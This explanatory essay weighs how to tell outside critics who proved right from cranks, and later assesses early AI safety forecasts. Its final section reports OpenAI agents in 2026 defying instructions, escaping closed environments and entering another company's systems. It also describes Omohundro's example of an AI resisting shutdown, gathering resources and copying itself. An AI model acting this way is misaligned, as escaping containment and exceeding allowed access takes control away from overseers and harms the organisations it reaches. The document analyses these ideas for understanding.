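In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked Arb to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the best-known science-fiction writers of the mid-20th century. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions, and Arb used only their non-fiction. The table shows their predictions about events at least 30 years away. The last column counts ambiguous cases and near misses as failures.

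| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving those out | Share right, counting them as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov was right on 48% of the predictions that Arb rated as difficult, Clarke on 58% and Heinlein on 6% (one out of 17). Karnofsky concluded in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that the three were mediocre but not hopeless.

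Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded much more harshly. He took futurists from Wikipedia's list and marked their predictions strictly as written. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others had made predictions that were too vague to score or were about dates still in the future.

The last column of the table shows that near misses explain only part of the gap between the two gradings. The graders also disagreed about what counts as a prediction. Luu ignored statements that something "may" happen, since they can't turn out false, while Arb marked some of them as correct. The choice of people mattered too. Luu's futurists were famous for predicting the future, and if the public rewards bold predictions, such people may be worse forecasters than novelists interested in science.

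Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts show how much the grading method matters. Karnofsky cites two projects that graded them. In the first, on forecasts for 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. In the second, on forecasts for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Using the second project's data, Luu found that only 3 of 105 forecasts would count as simply true if each one's ratings were averaged.

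Grading vague predictions always involves judgment. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door" and would be yours when you paid for it. Arb read this as a failed forecast of commercial space travel, but one reader thought Heinlein meant that governments could have it if they were willing to pay. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, used a language model to regrade the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. The model gave the same score as Arb on 7 of the 10 predictions both found, and was generally stricter.

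A high score isn't enough to show good judgment either. Luu also looked at Bryan Caplan, the economist who defended experts against Tetlock and had won all 23 of his public bets, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. This shows good sense, but someone who only takes the safe side of a bet will never be the first to warn of a disaster.

Luu's method is better for deciding whether to rely on a particular prediction, because a vague statement that comes roughly true is of little use to someone making plans. Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people can foresee anything about the distant future, and a near miss is some evidence that they can. *Futurism's Track Record*, which is based on wide reading rather than a scored sample, suggests that near misses happened because past futurists were fairly good at judging what technology could do but were often too optimistic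 about when, and had little ability to predict its social effects.

### Combining several signs

A correct prediction is one sign that a critic may be worth listening to. The likelihood ratio measures how useful that sign is by comparing how common it is among critics who prove right with how common it is among those who prove wrong.

*Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) gives an example in which 50% of skilled people and 5% of unskilled people succeed at something. If the two groups are the same size, 91% of those who succeed are skilled. That share depends on the ten-to-one ratio between the success rates, not the gap of 45 percentage points. If 95% of skilled people and 50% of unskilled people succeeded, the gap would be the same, but only 66% of those who succeeded would be skilled.

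The share of people who are skilled also matters. If 5% of people are skilled, and 50% of skilled people predict correctly compared with 5% of everyone else, about 34% of those who predict correctly are skilled. Someone who forgets this will trust most people who have made one correct prediction, even though about two-thirds of them were lucky.

The same calculation works for groups that warn of a danger. Suppose that 5% of such groups are right, so that the odds are 1 to 19, and that some sign is four times commoner among them. To find the new odds, multiply the old odds by the likelihood ratio:

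$$\frac{1}{19} \times 4 = \frac{4}{19}, \qquad \text{a chance of } \frac{4}{4+19} \approx 17\%$$

If 50 of 1,000 groups are right, and the sign appears in 40% of the right groups and 10% of the wrong ones, then 20 right groups and 95 wrong ones have it. A second, equally useful sign that is independent of the first multiplies the odds by four again, so a group with both signs has a 46% chance of being right. A third such sign raises the chance to 77%.

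Signs are rarely independent. A group that publishes its data is probably also more willing to publish its mistakes, since both come from a habit of openness, so counting the two separately overstates the evidence. Suppose that among groups with the first sign, the second appears in 80% of those that are right and 40% of those that are wrong. Even if the second sign is four times as common among right groups overall, it only doubles the odds for a group that already has the first. The chance that the group is right then rises from 17% to 30% instead of 46%. If a third sign overlaps to the same degree, the chance reaches 46% instead of 77%.

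| Signs present | Independent signs, 5% of groups right | Overlapping signs, 5% of groups right | Independent signs, 30% of groups right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| One | 17% | 17% | 63% |
| Two | 46% | 30% | 87% |
| Three | 77% | 46% | 96% |

Nobody knows the right starting figure. The 5% is an assumption in the range of Luu's scores, while 30% is closer to Heinlein's. Mazur's figure, for warnings that had become public controversies, is 58%. A group that starts at 30% needs only one good sign to be more likely right than wrong, while a group that starts at 5% needs three independent ones.

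A famous success may have a very low likelihood ratio. By mid-2005 the idea of a housing bubble was already common, so repeating it did little to distinguish good judges from bad ones. If people who overreact make a correct call more often than careful people do, as in Denrell and Fang's model, the ratio is below one and the success should lower a listener's trust in the forecaster.

### Belief and precaution

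Someone who thinks a warning has a 5% chance of being right should not believe it, but may still have good reason to act on it. Most people who insure a house, for example, expect that it won't burn down.

Suppose the danger would cost $100 billion and a precaution would halve the damage. At a 5% chance of the danger, the precaution is worth up to $2.5 billion (0.05 × 0.5 × $100 billion). If one good sign raises the chance to 17.4%, it is worth up to about $8.7 billion. The group is still probably wrong in both cases, and paying for the precaution does not mean that the group has won the argument or that its other claims deserve more trust.

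Karnofsky reasons this way about his claim that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. He argues that even if forecasts about AI are no better than Asimov's, or are as bad as Heinlein's, the possibility deserves much more attention than it gets. This supports studying the question, which takes few resources compared with what might be at stake. It is a much weaker argument for measures that take a lot of resources, especially if the forecasts are like Heinlein's difficult ones.

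The argument for precaution is easy to abuse, because the people who issue a warning usually also estimate the harm. If they claim that the harm is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify any cost. Precautions can do harm themselves, as the swine flu vaccinations of 1976 may have done. Governments also hear many warnings. If a government spent $2.5 billion on precautions in response to each of 20 warnings, and each had a 5% chance of being right about a $50 billion danger, it would spend $50 billion to save an expected $50 billion. It would do better to start with cheap precautions and those that help against several dangers at once, such as emergency stocks of fuel.

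## What separates the outsiders who proved right from cranks?

Philosophers, sociologists and two former American security officials have each proposed signs of good judgment in critics. A sign helps only if critics who prove right show it more often than critics who prove wrong, and only if a reader can see it before the outcome is known. Most of the proposed signs sound sensible, so the useful test is whether critics who turned out to be wrong showed them too.

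### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose reasonably between two experts who disagree: the arguments on each side, the number of other experts who agree, the opinion of qualified judges (including the degrees they award), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson usually can't check the technical steps of an argument, but can notice that one side keeps answering objections and the other doesn't. Goldman treats this as indirect evidence that the first side knows more. He warns that speed and polish are poor evidence, since a trained debater has both. An SEC examiner who knew little about options could still have noticed that Markopolos raised and answered the best objection to his own case, that Madoff might be trading privately with banks.

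Counting experts works only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. If $H$ is the claim, $X$ means that one expert believes it, and $Y$ means that a second expert does too, the evidence from both is

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose the first expert accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a ratio of 4. The second expert's contribution depends on how often the two agree when the claim is true and when it is false.

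| Second expert | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Ratio for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 80% | 20% | 16 |
| Checks some of the first expert's reasons | 90% | 60% | 6 |
| Repeats whatever the first expert says | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Repeats the first expert half the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 4 |

A guru with a thousand obedient followers therefore counts as one independent opinion. The same goes for official bodies. The doctrine that infections rarely travel through the air dated from 1910, so agencies that repeated it in 2020 without checking it added little evidence for it.

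*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) mentions an objection by David Coady and Jennifer Lackey. Most scientists who accept climate change have not analysed the data and trust the specialists instead, yet their agreement counts for something because they are good at choosing whom to trust. Goldman's formula can accommodate this because people who choose their authorities well will accept a true claim more often than a false one, as does the second expert in the table, who checks some of the reasons.

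Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. With no other evidence, that is a good reason to trust a company's report less. But Markopolos also had an interest, since he wanted a reward, and he was right. Readers who can check the work are better off doing that than judging it by the source's interests.

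Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence of expertise, because a question that only experts can answer today may be easy for anyone to answer later. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must have some special knowledge.

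Outsiders who warn of rare disasters seldom have a long track record, and a short one can mislead. Kory and Marik were right about steroids for Covid, then months later were wrong about ivermectin for the same disease. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives broader reasons to doubt that tests like Goldman's reliably move a layperson from uncertainty to a better-justified judgment.

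### Knowing enough to join the argument

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans classify people by what they can do in a field. Someone with contributory expertise can add to its research. Someone with interactional expertise can discuss the research with specialists but can't do it. Collins himself is the model case of interactional expertise. He studied physicists who were searching for gravitational waves and, according to a review in American Scientist, came to know the subject well enough to pass for an expert, although he could not perform the experiments or work through the mathematics.

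Neither kind of expertise requires a certificate. Collins and Evans's main example comes from Brian Wynne's research on sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident landed on their hills. The farmers knew how their sheep behaved and how rainwater moved across the land, and had lived beside a nuclear plant for decades, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans count the farmers as contributory experts, and argue that the scientists needed only enough interactional expertise to understand them. If the scientists wouldn't make the effort, the farmers needed a representative who spoke the scientists' language. The AIDS activists who learned how drug trials worked represented themselves.

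Collins and Evans argue that scientists have no special authority outside their own specialities. Duesberg, for example, had no special authority on studies of who fell ill and why.

Still, interactional expertise is a reason to let someone into a discussion, but it doesn't show that they are right. Contributors to The Oil Drum could discuss oil wells and reservoirs competently, and Kory and Marik were experienced doctors. Collins and Evans think the public mostly settles disputes among qualified people by relying on reports that scientists have reached a consensus. Their example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion could take place at room temperature. Most people reject it, although its co-founder Martin Fleischmann was extremely well qualified and kept believing in it. Relying on reported consensus is usually sensible, but in March 2020 it would have led a newspaper reader to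 conclude that Covid was not airborne.

### Trespassing

Linus Pauling won Nobel prizes for chemistry and for peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Trials found no such effects. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) calls this kind of claim trespassing, because the person passes judgment in a field where they lack the evidence or the skills. He sets aside people with no special expertise, so his argument applies mainly to critics from another field.

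Experts who trespass on another field might claim that it has no relevant evidence, that evidence from their own field already settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks these defences rarely work, and he uses research on learning to test the one about skills. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys fired BB guns at a target under water. When the experimenters changed the depth, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than the others. Their knowledge carried over because the new task was almost the same. In another study, experimenters told children that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain is. They placed the question among ordinary mathematics problems, and about three-quarters of the children answered with a number.

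Peak-oil forecasters may have gone wrong by applying Hubbert's curve, which had worked for the United States, to the whole world, where the total amount of recoverable oil was much less certain.

Ballantyne admits that most important questions cross the boundaries between fields, and he advises people never to trespass alone. Brown in effect followed this advice when he asked Sokal to check the mathematics behind the positivity ratio. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think that trespassing is justified more often than most philosophers recognise, but only for people who are good at judging when to defer and to whom.

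Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* discusses who gets to draw the boundaries of expertise. This mattered during Covid because how a virus spreads is partly a medical question and partly a question about the physics of small particles. The hospital clinicians who advised the WHO could have accused the aerosol scientists of trespassing on medicine, but could just as easily have been accused of trespassing on physics.

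### Bubbles and echo chambers

Nguyen calls a group an epistemic bubble if its members don't hear the other side, and an echo chamber if they hear it but have learned to distrust anyone who argues for it. Giving people in a bubble the arguments they have missed can burst it. The same arguments may strengthen an echo chamber, because its leaders have predicted them. If a leader has warned that journalists will call the group liars, members can take each article that does so as evidence that the leader was right.

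His example is Pizzagate, an online story that a restaurant was holding children for a ring connected to leading Democrats. A believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no children and surrendered. Members of the forum where the story had grown decided that the gunman was a paid actor.

As a quick check, Nguyen's *Escape the echo chamber* suggests asking whether a community's beliefs lead members to distrust any outsider who rejects its central dogmas. Nguyen concedes that such distrust can be right. An opponent of the Nazis during their rise in Germany would have done well to believe that most people were corrupt and hostile to the truth, so the reason for the distrust matters. Cardiff University's *Am I in an echo chamber?* compares echo chambers with medical researchers, who also ignore most outsiders but are supposed to listen to anyone who shows enough knowledge.

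John James, the AIDS newsletter writer, does well on this test because he doubted the researchers' objectivity without calling them corrupt, whereas Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud.

The test works less well for telling groups that were right from groups that were wrong. The Housing Bubble Blog published mostly bearish posts and comments, so it looks like a mild epistemic bubble, but it was right about house prices. The Oil Drum tolerated open disagreement, but its best-known forecasts failed. Nguyen's distinction is probably better for predicting whether a group will notice its mistakes than whether it has made any.

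### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R. P. Eddy studied disasters that happened after officials ignored an expert's warning, including Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Their book *Warnings* calls these experts Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. In The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke argues that Cassandras have enough in common that people can distinguish them from baseless alarmists in advance.

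Clarke and Eddy's "Cassandra coefficient" covers the warning, the people who must act on it, the person who gives it, and the critics. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, counts 24 factors and notes that Clarke and Eddy leave the weighting to an analyst's judgment.

Clarke told Big Think that the person giving the warning matters most. A typical Cassandra is an internationally recognised expert who works from data, feels personally responsible for giving the warning and has never predicted a disaster before. He also asks whether critics dispute the data or simply dismiss the warning. This question is useful for Markopolos's case, since Lamore commented on his motives and did not identify an error in his arithmetic.

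But the profile would have excluded McBride and Brown, who were not recognised experts in the fields they criticised, and it fits Duesberg fairly well. Many of the other factors are reasons officials ignore warnings, such as that nothing similar has happened before, nobody is clearly responsible, or the person giving the warning is unpleasant. Officials would ignore a false warning for the same reasons, so these factors are no evidence that a warning is true.

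The historical cases are also selected by outcome, since Clarke and Eddy began with disasters that had happened. A reader of The Penn Gazette pointed out that he could start a blog for every major city, forecast a severe downturn in each, and be right in a few.

Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, by a professional investor, found that Clarke and Eddy were better than average at choosing warnings but had not explained how they did it. The reviewer used their method to score Markopolos's warning about Madoff's fraud, one of the book's own examples. The scores were high for Markopolos, moderate for the decision-makers, and low for the warning and the critics, which would have given the case fairly low priority.

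The book includes AI among its seven possible future disasters and casts Eliezer Yudkowsky as the Cassandra. The reviewer thought the chapter described his concerns fairly well but found two significant mistakes. Clarke and Eddy wrote that nearly all the relevant experts expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly makes itself more capable, within seventy years. The reviewer said that fewer than half did, and that Clarke and Eddy may have confused an intelligence explosion with AI reaching human level. They also described Yudkowsky as hoping for a system of checks and balances on advanced AI. The reviewer replied that, in the scenario Yudkowsky feared, this would be like mice trying to control humans.

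The mistake about expert opinion is more serious for anyone using the book to judge warnings, because Yudkowsky would hardly have been a Cassandra on that point if nearly all the experts had already agreed.

### Eight signs and eight cases

The table compares four critics or groups who proved right with four who proved wrong on eight signs. "Partly" in the refutation row means the claim implied a test but the critic did not name one. A question mark means the evidence is too thin to decide. The ratings are judgments made for this reference about a few chosen cases whose outcomes were already known, and another reader could reasonably rate several of them differently.

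| Sign | Right: McBride (housing) | Right: Markopolos (Madoff) | Right: aerosol scientists | Right: Brown (positivity ratio) | Wrong: The Oil Drum | Wrong: Duesberg (HIV) | Wrong: ivermectin promoters | Wrong: Ehrlich (famine, metals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data that others can check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stated mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
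| Stated result that would refute the claim | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Rejects other alarms | Later | ? | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Open correction among members | Yes | Partly | ? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Specialists join over time | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | ? | ? |
| Reason why the experts would err | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
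| Answers the best critics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |

### Signs that do not sort the cases

Both the outsiders who proved right and those who proved wrong had checkable data and a stated mechanism. The peak-oil bloggers had official production statistics and a mathematical theory of depletion, but their forecast failed. The ivermectin promoters could point to published trials and to a laboratory experiment in which the drug killed the virus.

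These two signs are still somewhat useful, because critics without them seldom become well known enough to appear in a table like this one. They also help distinguish between claims by the same person, such as Bev Harris's well-supported warning about insecure voting machines and her unsupported claim about fraud in 2004.

The easiest sign for a critic to produce is a reason why the experts would err. Clarke says the staff who read Markopolos's calculations were lawyers and didn't understand them. Few psychologists could have checked equations from fluid dynamics. But critics who were wrong could find equally plausible reasons. Official energy agencies might want to reassure the public, AIDS researchers had built careers on HIV, and drug companies earn little from a cheap old drug. These reasons could all be true without making the critics' claims any more likely.

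Stating what would refute a claim does not distinguish the outsiders who proved right from those who proved wrong. Wrong forecasters can also be specific. Ehrlich agreed to a ten-year bet with clear terms, and several Oil Drum contributors gave dates and production figures. Clear forecasts are still worth asking for because they let everyone find out sooner when a forecast is wrong.

Rejecting other alarms ought to be a strong sign that a critic isn't a crank, because people who overreact to weak evidence will raise many alarms. These cases offer too little evidence to test this. The aerosol scientists played down the danger from contaminated surfaces while they warned about airborne spread. McBride's clearest rejections of other alarms came in 2011 and 2018, too late to help anyone judge him in 2005. Markopolos and Brown are famous for one accusation each.

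### Signs that sort them better

In three of the four cases where outsiders were wrong, they did not correct themselves openly. The exception was The Oil Drum, where Staniford and others argued with their colleagues in public, and Staniford later admitted that the world had not passed peak oil. Open correction is also a partly circular test, because cranks by definition don't correct themselves, and nobody can see this until their claim has failed. A reader deciding whether to trust a young group can at least look at how it handles small mistakes.

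Specialists joined three of the four critics who were right. Dungey, who had worked in mortgage lending, became McBride's co-writer, and Sokal and Friedman worked with Brown. The WHO eventually brought some of the aerosol scientists into its discussions. Markopolos is the exception, because although some professionals privately avoided Madoff, nobody with authority took up the case in the eight years after the first warning. Peak oil also had a specialist supporter, the Princeton geologist Deffeyes.

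Goldman's point about independence suggests how to weigh specialists' support for an outsider's claim. Support from a specialist who began as a sceptic, checked the claim and changed sides is good evidence, while support from one who already agreed, or who knows a different part of the subject, adds much less.

The outsiders who proved right differed most clearly from the cranks in answering their best critics. The optimists' main explanation for high house prices was rising incomes and cheaper mortgages, and McBride allowed for both before he called houses overvalued. Brown and his colleagues published a reply to Fredrickson's defence. By contrast, commenters on The Oil Drum tended to dismiss politics and economics. Duesberg never convincingly explained the difference in death rates between haemophiliacs with and without HIV, and the ivermectin promoters rejected the large trials.

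Hindsight makes this sign look more reliable than it is, because the best critic is easier to recognise once the argument is over. When Kory spoke to the Senate committee in December 2020, the results of the large ivermectin trials were not yet out. The comparison of haemophiliacs appeared eight years after Duesberg first published his theory. Good answers can also support a wrong conclusion. Himmelberg, Mayer and Sinai dealt with the obvious weakness in their housing formula but still missed the bubble.

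Eight cases can prove little. All four critics who were right answered their best opponents, and none of the four who were wrong fully did, so the likelihood ratio is infinite. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each side, which makes the rates 5 in 6 and 1 in 6, a ratio of 5. If 5% of outside groups are right overall, one that answers its best opponents has roughly a 21% chance of being right. Even this is probably too high, since the person who rated the cases knew the outcomes.

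### Ridicule, sincerity, confidence and persecution

Ridicule doesn't show that a critic is right, though some critics treat it as a sign that they are on to something. Doctors dismissed Pauling as a crackpot and he was wrong, but Markopolos was right even though Lamore thought he was on a fishing expedition.

Sincerity doesn't show which outsiders will prove right either. Burry and Ackman both held on to expensive bets while other investors doubted them, which is strong evidence that both were sincere, but only Burry's bet paid off.

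Confidence may count slightly against a critic. Markopolos admitted to the SEC that he had no hard evidence, while Kory told the Senate committee that people who took ivermectin would not get sick. In Tetlock's study, the experts who sounded most certain also forecast worst. Clarke describes Cassandras as people who believe very strongly in their own analysis, but that description would also fit Duesberg.

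Persecution can be real, as it was for the Financial Times reporters whom BaFin accused of market manipulation. But a group that expects persecution can interpret any criticism as proof of it, as Nguyen explains in an account of echo chambers. The auditors' failure to find €1.9 billion showed that Wirecard's accounts were not honest, which neither the complaint against the reporters nor their protests could show.

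## What dangers did the early AI safety community foresee, and what did it get wrong?

The early AI safety community predicted that AI would matter enormously, that AI systems would gather resources and resist limits, that a small team would write the first powerful system, that its abilities would then jump suddenly, and that the likely result would be human extinction. AI does now matter enormously, but no small team wrote it. It is too early to judge the extinction forecast.

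### From the Extropians to *Superintelligence*

The community began among the Extropians, technological optimists who argued on a mailing list in the 1990s. Yudkowsky and Bostrom took part, as did the economist Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, the idea of building machines atom by atom. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for The Observer, introduced them as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" whose members wanted to live forever and privatise the oceans. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was also critical, writing in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) that they wanted to push every kind of technology ahead as fast as possible.

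The extropians still spent a lot of time on danger. The archive behind *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* holds about 256,000 messages. In *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) was constantly surprised that the list had already covered so much of today's argument about AI and human survival in 1996.

In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought that someone would almost certainly misuse it to destroy humanity. He hoped a superhuman AI would arrive first, and in 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build one. He later decided that such an AI would itself be deadly unless its designers gave it the right goals. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes how the institute moved from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk from unfriendly AI. The institute's main early funders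 included the investor Peter Thiel and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 for his essays on reasoning, and many of its readers came to share his concern about AI. Bostrom gave the argument its academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an AI that quickly overtook human intelligence might gain a decisive lead over everyone else. Its goals would not necessarily be humane, because a very capable system could pursue almost any aim. Whatever its aim, it would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Bostrom thought the likely result was catastrophe unless its makers had worked out how to control it beforehand.

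### How far outside were they?

The central idea came from established scientists. In 1949 John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, suggested that machines above a certain complexity could build others more complex than themselves, which Muehlhauser (2012) regarded as very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, stated that idea outright in 1965. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues) summarises it as the claim that machines smart enough to improve themselves would keep finding further improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control systems, warned in *Science* in 1960 that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running,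 they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

These were occasional remarks by people who mainly worked on other things. The group that studied the danger full-time was much further outside the establishment. Yudkowsky was self-taught and had no degree, and donations funded his institute.

The early AI safety community was already mixing with credentialed scientists by October 2013, when MIRI held a strategy meeting with three sympathetic critics, two of them scientists at Stanford. By 2015 Stuart Russell was warning about the dangers of AI at the movement's conferences, so only forecasts from about 2014 or earlier count as the outsiders' own.

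### What AI researchers said at the time

In 2008 the AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell chaired it, and AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Tom Mitchell. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The panel suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". In 2015 Ng compared fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

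In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman wrote that the panel saw the warnings as coming "from outside AI" and as too alarmist. He reported that within five years a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their view, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work.

These converts' views are stronger evidence than those of researchers who agreed all along, but the converts changed their minds because AI was progressing faster than they expected. This made the outsiders' subject more urgent but did not confirm their account of how things would go wrong.

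### AI would matter greatly

The early AI safety community's broadest claim has come true. According to Matthews, companies were on track to invest $650 billion to $700 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026. The AAAI panel also took AI's effects on society seriously, so the outsiders' advantage was that they expected radical effects and treated them as urgent.

A sceptical reader replied to Matthews that films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984) had made superintelligent machines familiar long before. This is a good reason not to credit the community with inventing the idea, but a weaker objection to the forecast, because few viewers of *The Terminator* changed careers because of it.

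The more serious problem is that the same circle expected several technologies to transform the world. In 1995 Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five other Extropians estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would consume asteroids. Tabarrok revisited these forecasts, and Matthews cites the results as an example of such speculation going badly wrong.

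Some of the group's ideas were too tentative to grade as predictions. In *Interesting Pieces of the Future*, Yudkowsky (1999) suggested that software matching people with products would eliminate the entire marketing industry, but he described the items on his list as possibilities and "not necessarily predictions".

Anyone choosing among the Extropians' concerns in 1999 had no obvious reason to pick AI, since even Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would be the first to threaten everyone. A group that expects many revolutions will probably anticipate at least one of them early. The community's later record is somewhat better, because by 2014 it had dropped most of the other subjects and staked its reputation on AI.

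### AI systems would seek resources and resist limits

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known version of the claim that an AI could become dangerous by pursuing an ordinary goal, without any malice. His example was a chess-playing robot. Nobody tells it to value its own survival, but it can't win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. More computing power would help it win, so it has a reason to acquire more. Omohundro wrote that unless its designers took special care, the robot would try to break into other machines and copy itself.

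In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents acted against their instructions, broke out of their closed environments, and got into another company's systems. Omohundro had described something close to this 18 years earlier.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had already chosen his paper as one of five famous predictions to examine in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, so it was not picked out after the event as a lucky guess.

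Omohundro's reasoning fits today's systems less well than his conclusion does. He imagined an agent that has a fixed goal and calculates the best way to reach it. A language model first learns to predict text, and further training then shapes its behaviour, so it has no written goal that anyone can look up. Such a system might break a rule because doing so helps it finish a task, or because training rewarded something its makers didn't intend. Neither explanation requires concern for its own survival. Omohundro was right that AI systems would sometimes do these things, but his stronger claim that almost any advanced system will do them unless its makers prevent it remains unproven.

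### A small team would write it by hand

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected this and similar forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky's institute also planned a new programming language, Flare, and claimed in the documentation that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. In 2005 Yudkowsky still thought that, with a better theory of AI, a few brilliant people could build such a system.

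He defended a version of this view in a 2008 debate with Hanson. He pictured a team taking some new insights down to a basement and writing a program smart enough to reprogram itself. He argued that a program for general intelligence should not be very long, because a person's genetic information, which includes the instructions for building a brain, fits in less than a gigabyte. He also pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains resemble ours but who do no science, as a sign that a small improvement in design can have enormous effects.

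Hanson answered that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", meaning the knowledge a system takes in. Hanson did not foresee modern machine learning, but Garfinkel rightly judges that Hanson's side of the debate fits what happened better, since developers have needed vast amounts of data and computing power. The genome argument was right in one respect, since the code that trains a language model can be fairly short, but running that code can still be extremely expensive.

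Even at MIRI, not everyone made this mistake. At the 2013 meeting, its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, said the easiest and fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and other narrow methods. But he and Yudkowsky thought a safe AI would need a different design from the ground up, so MIRI was preparing for a kind of system that nobody else was building.

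### The jump would be sudden

In the 2008 debate Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on how large a jump he had in mind. Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week, once an AI had developed the right nanotechnology. Twenty orders of magnitude is a factor of $10^{20}$, or about 66 doublings:

$$\frac{7 \times 24 \text{ hours}}{\log_2 10^{20}} \approx \frac{168}{66.4} \approx 2.5 \text{ hours per doubling}$$

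An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

The scenario also wrongly implied that AI would have little effect on the world until the jump came. AI systems improved in public over many years, and several companies sold each new generation to customers before anyone had built a system that could do everything a person can.

Yudkowsky's defenders can say that the jump he described would begin when an AI can redesign itself, which has not happened yet. That is fair, but it would have been more convincing if he had said in 2008 that AI would first become a huge industry. A very fast takeoff remains possible. Garfinkel later clarified that he objected to anyone having been highly confident of one in the 2000s, before its supporters had answered the obvious arguments for a slower rise.

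### Extinction would follow

Yudkowsky recalls that in the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%. By 2022 he thought it virtually certain that AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone.

The original argument relied heavily on a sudden jump. If one project leaps ahead of the world in a week, nobody can correct a mistake in its AI's goals, and a single mistake may be enough for disaster. If progress takes years, people can see smaller failures first and respond. Garfinkel points out that by 2022 many people in the field no longer found the sudden version convincing, while Yudkowsky had become more certain. He may have found other reasons, but the arguments behind the 50% figure had weakened.

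Another support was a set of "coherence arguments" based on a theorem about rational choice by von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. A trader could charge it a penny for each swap to a fruit it prefers, and repeat the cycle forever. An agent that avoids such losses must choose as if it were maximising a single score. Proponents concluded that powerful AI would therefore be a single-minded maximiser, the dangerous kind of system.

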